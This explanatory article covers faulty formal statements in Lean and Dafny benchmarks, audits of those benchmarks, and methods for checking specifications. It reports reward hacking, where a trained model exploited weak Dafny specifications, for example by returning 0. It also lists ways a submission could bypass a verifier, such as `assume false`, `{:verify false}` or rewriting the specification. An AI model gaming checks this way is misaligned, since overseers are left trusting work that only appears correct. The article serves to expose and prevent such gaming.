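A theorem is *vacuous* if it is true only because its assumptions contradict each other, so that no case satisfies them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an Olympiad problem about an infinite word whose shortest repeating period is N. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. That includes 0, but every word matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so the assumptions contradict each other. A model wrote a short proof that derives the contradiction without using the rest of the problem. Restricting the assumption to positive numbers fixes the statement.

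Other statements omit a condition. One problem is to prove that 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The first Lean version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be in the same place. A group theory exercise is to find a prime number with a certain property, but the Lean version omitted the word "prime", which made the task trivial because the number 1 works.

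It can take some mathematics to tell whether an omission matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise as faulty because it omits a condition they describe as necessary, that a vector space is finite-dimensional. But the exercise only needs a subspace that complements the kernel of a linear map. The axiom of choice, which Lean includes, provides one in any dimension, so the Lean version is a correct generalisation.

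A third kind of fault comes from definitions that differ from ordinary usage. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so its library defines x/0 as 0 and the square root of a negative number as 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. One benchmark problem asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true because b = a + 2 always works. For example, a = 1 gives b = 3, and 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In the Lean version, 9 − 12 is 0, so the formula gives 5. No other b gives 2 either, so the Lean statement is false.

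Finally, a submission may be able to change the statement. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program's specification is in the same file as its code. A model could replace the requirement that the output be sorted with `true`, or add a condition that the input be empty. In Lean, benchmark writers often mark an unproved theorem with `sorry`, which lets later proofs cite it as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without making it available to other proofs. Comparator protects Lean rewards from direct edits by checking that the statement is unchanged.

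### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used benchmarks. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns in a Lean statement, such as a division, and try to prove that the risk cannot arise, for example that the divisor is never zero. If the proof fails, the program issues a warning. Other programs search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and added axioms, and can prove that a statement is faulty.

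The table gives one version of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The 13 versions they checked contain 10,318 problems, with 4,833 findings and 398 proven faults. These totals are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and most findings are only warnings. Half of the proven faults are axioms in ProverBench.

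The number of proven faults is also far below the actual number. *Ground False*, a separate audit, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found that 104 (28%) were false and another 100 differed from the original problem in some other way. The automatic checkers had proved only five faults in ProofNet. They cannot compare a Lean statement with the English one, and a false statement may have no small counterexample for them to find.

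Language models can make that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its warnings were correct.

Faulty statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. The researchers corrected 20 provably faulty problems and gave both versions to two models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

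For training, a statement that is too weak is worse than one that can't be proved. If a statement can't be proved, every answer in its GRPO group gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from it. But if a statement is too weak because its assumptions contradict each other, the model can get full reward by finding the contradiction, and training will reinforce looking for contradictions.

Translation errors also matter when a model has to write the formal statement itself. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested systems that translate an Olympiad problem into Lean and then prove it. The best combination succeeded on about 36% of problems. The published success rates, 97% for translation and 69% for proof, would imply about 67% if they were accurate and the two steps failed independently.

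### Reinforcement learning with Dafny

A verifier for ordinary programs can supply rewards too. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write Dafny programs that pass its verifier. This program, adapted from one of Tan's examples, adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Total(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
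{
  s := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n && s == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    s := s + k;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The `invariant` line is a hint that helps Dafny reason about the loop. Dafny translates the program into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver, which has to prove three things about the invariant:

- It holds at the start, where k and s are both 0.
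- Each pass through the loop preserves it, because k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.
- It implies the specification at the end, where k = n.

Without a strong enough invariant, Dafny rejects the program even if the code is correct.

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 618 programming tasks and kept 265 others for validation. A program earned 1 if it compiled, passed the verifier and obeyed the anti-cheating rules. It earned 0.1 if it compiled and obeyed the rules but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The rules required the program's preconditions and postconditions to match the originals, apart from whitespace. They also banned commands that bypass the verifier, such as `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept a contradiction, and `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off. A text comparison of the conditions would miss a submission that redefined `sorted`,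 as it would miss the redefined "prime" in Lean.

The average validation reward was 0.022 before training and peaked at 0.581. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752. Tan interprets this gap as overfitting to the training tasks. The thesis abstract gives the improvement as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are average rewards, which include partial credit for compiling, so 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs passed.

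Overfitting does not explain why the rewards were so high. Tan read some of the validation answers and found that many exploited weak specifications. For example, one task required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Tan calls this *specification hacking*. Both sets of tasks came from the same source, so the same trick could raise the reward on both, and comparing the two rewards would not reveal it.

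In another task, the specification used a helper function that computes the remaining area of a farm, and the model's answer just called that function. This answer is correct on every valid input, so a user might be happy with it. It is a problem only because the designers wanted the model to learn to write the calculation. Tan examined five validation tasks at each checkpoint, which is too few to estimate how common either kind of answer was.

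Tan then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. On these, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Better specifications made the reward more meaningful but harder to get, which left the model with fewer successes to learn from.

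A 30-billion-parameter model went from solving 5.4% of validation tasks to 31.1% when it could see the verifier's error messages and had four attempts per task. The abstract instead compares 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous run, which used a smaller model, one attempt and a different measure. Tan acknowledges that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages. The model also rarely used the messages successfully, since 87 of the 90 successful validation attempts in the logs were first tries.

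### A verified compression library

Real software shows how much a good specification can achieve and where its protection ends. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original:

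decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip. The investigator removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent look for bugs. The agent ran the library 105,823,818 times on automatically generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

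One was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this parser, which reads a file's size from the archive and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive that lists a file size of several exabytes crashes the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, this sum wraps around to 23. The program can then write far more data than the reserved memory can hold. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the proofs could not have revealed this overflow.

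The proofs covered the compression method, including its checksums and its Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. But the main theorem would be a poor reward by itself, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, not damaged or malicious files. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of the statement being proved, but a model can still game a reward based on a statement like this one.

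The specification has since improved. Slides from Lean (2026) show a June version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the maximum output size, which was previously fixed at 1 gigabyte.

### Ways to check a specification

Mistakes can still get through when experts write the statements and check each other's work. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 research papers, and reviewed each in depth. AI models then audited the Lean versions repeatedly and found mistakes in 11. For another seven, the Lean version was faithful but the published theorem omitted a necessary assumption. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1. Most mathematicians would ignore such a case, but a formal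 statement has to exclude it.

After the team fixed these problems, nobody reported any more in the weeks before the paper appeared. That is encouraging, but the reviewers and AI auditors may have missed something important. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which used 227 textbook statements, a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

A designer can also prove simple facts, often called sanity lemmas, that should follow from a specification. For sorting, one such fact is that the output has the same length as the input. Requiring the output to be ordered does not guarantee this, so trying to prove it would expose the empty-list loophole. But it does follow from the third specification in the table, which still accepts [1, 1, 2], so the designer has to choose the right facts to test. One example that satisfies all the assumptions is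 enough to rule out a vacuous theorem. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to consider tests on special cases, but did not measure how many mistakes those tests caught.

Another method is to run the specification on outputs from programs known to be right or wrong, as in the sorting table. It should accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one. A designer who tried only the empty list would have approved the second specification, so the method depends on choosing wrong programs that expose the specification's flaws. There is less evidence for this method than for expert review. Tan cites Clover, a system that checks code, specification and description against one another, as showing that weak specifications can be exploited unless someone tests their strength.

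De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one always gives the same result. This avoids the risk of forgetting a condition, but any bug in the slow program becomes part of the requirement. Such a specification can also be too strict. Two good compressors may produce different files from the same data, and it would reject one of them.

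If a trusted formal statement already exists, a designer can compare a new version with it. Proving that each implies the other is not enough, because any two statements that Lean can prove are logically equivalent. "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" imply each other, since the proof of each implication can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a proof that turns one statement into the other by a restricted set of steps, such as rearranging its parts or applying an equation from Lean's library.

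On 1,303 pairs of statements, their automatic search accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent ones. An earlier method, BEq+, accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs and ten that were not equivalent. On 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled as a harder test, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new method none. When a language model wrote the proofs and a program checked their steps, the share of equivalent pairs accepted rose to 81.1% on a set of 407, and the program rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs. With only 104 such pairs, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, and nobody had trained a model to find pairs that the program would wrongly accept.

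Such comparisons are already used as rewards for models that translate mathematics into Lean, so their weaknesses can affect the statements the next model writes. A new version that repeats a mistake in the trusted one will still pass. As with multiple kernels, a second, independently written version helps only if its mistakes are different. Both versions may share a mistake if they follow a published theorem that omits a necessary assumption.
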